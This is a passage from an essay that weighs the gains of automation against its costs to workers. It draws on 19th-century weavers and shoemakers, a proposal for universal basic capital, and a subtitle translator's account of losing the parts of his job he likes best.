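One reply is that the gains from factory production outweighed the harm to craft workers. Cloth and shoes became cheaper, and most historians agree that British real wages grew steadily from the later 1830s. Few people would now choose to go back to hand-spun clothing. Parliament also eventually responded, introducing factory inspection in 1833 and, in the 1840s, repealing the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. AI could bring comparable gains in medicine and education, and these may reach consumers sooner than the gains from factory production reached the Lancashire weavers' neighbours.

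Most of the weavers did not live to benefit. Joel Mokyr, an optimist about the period, accepts that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to rise. Cheaper cloth did little for weavers, since clothing was a small part of what families bought. Sanitation was also poor in parts of Manchester, where 33 privies served 7,095 people. In American shoemaking, by Cockriel's estimates, the savings were about one and a half times the losses of shoemakers and their children. Those who gained could have fully compensated those who lost and kept nearly a third of the gain, but nobody arranged such compensation.

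Autor and Thompson propose "universal basic capital," which would give every person shares in productive assets from birth, so that people would own part of the machines that replaced them. This would spread the gains more widely, but a shoemaker who had lost his trade would have received the same shares as everybody else.

Money would not replace everything that workers lose to automation. In *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor describes Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. He has to judge when two characters know each other well enough to switch to the informal word for "you", and he enjoys finding a Czech joke to match an English one. Translators like him feel that they are losing the parts of the job they like best. O'Connor does not think this loss would be regrettable in every job. Warehouse workers had told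 her years earlier that they felt treated like robots, and she had hoped that real robots would take over their work.
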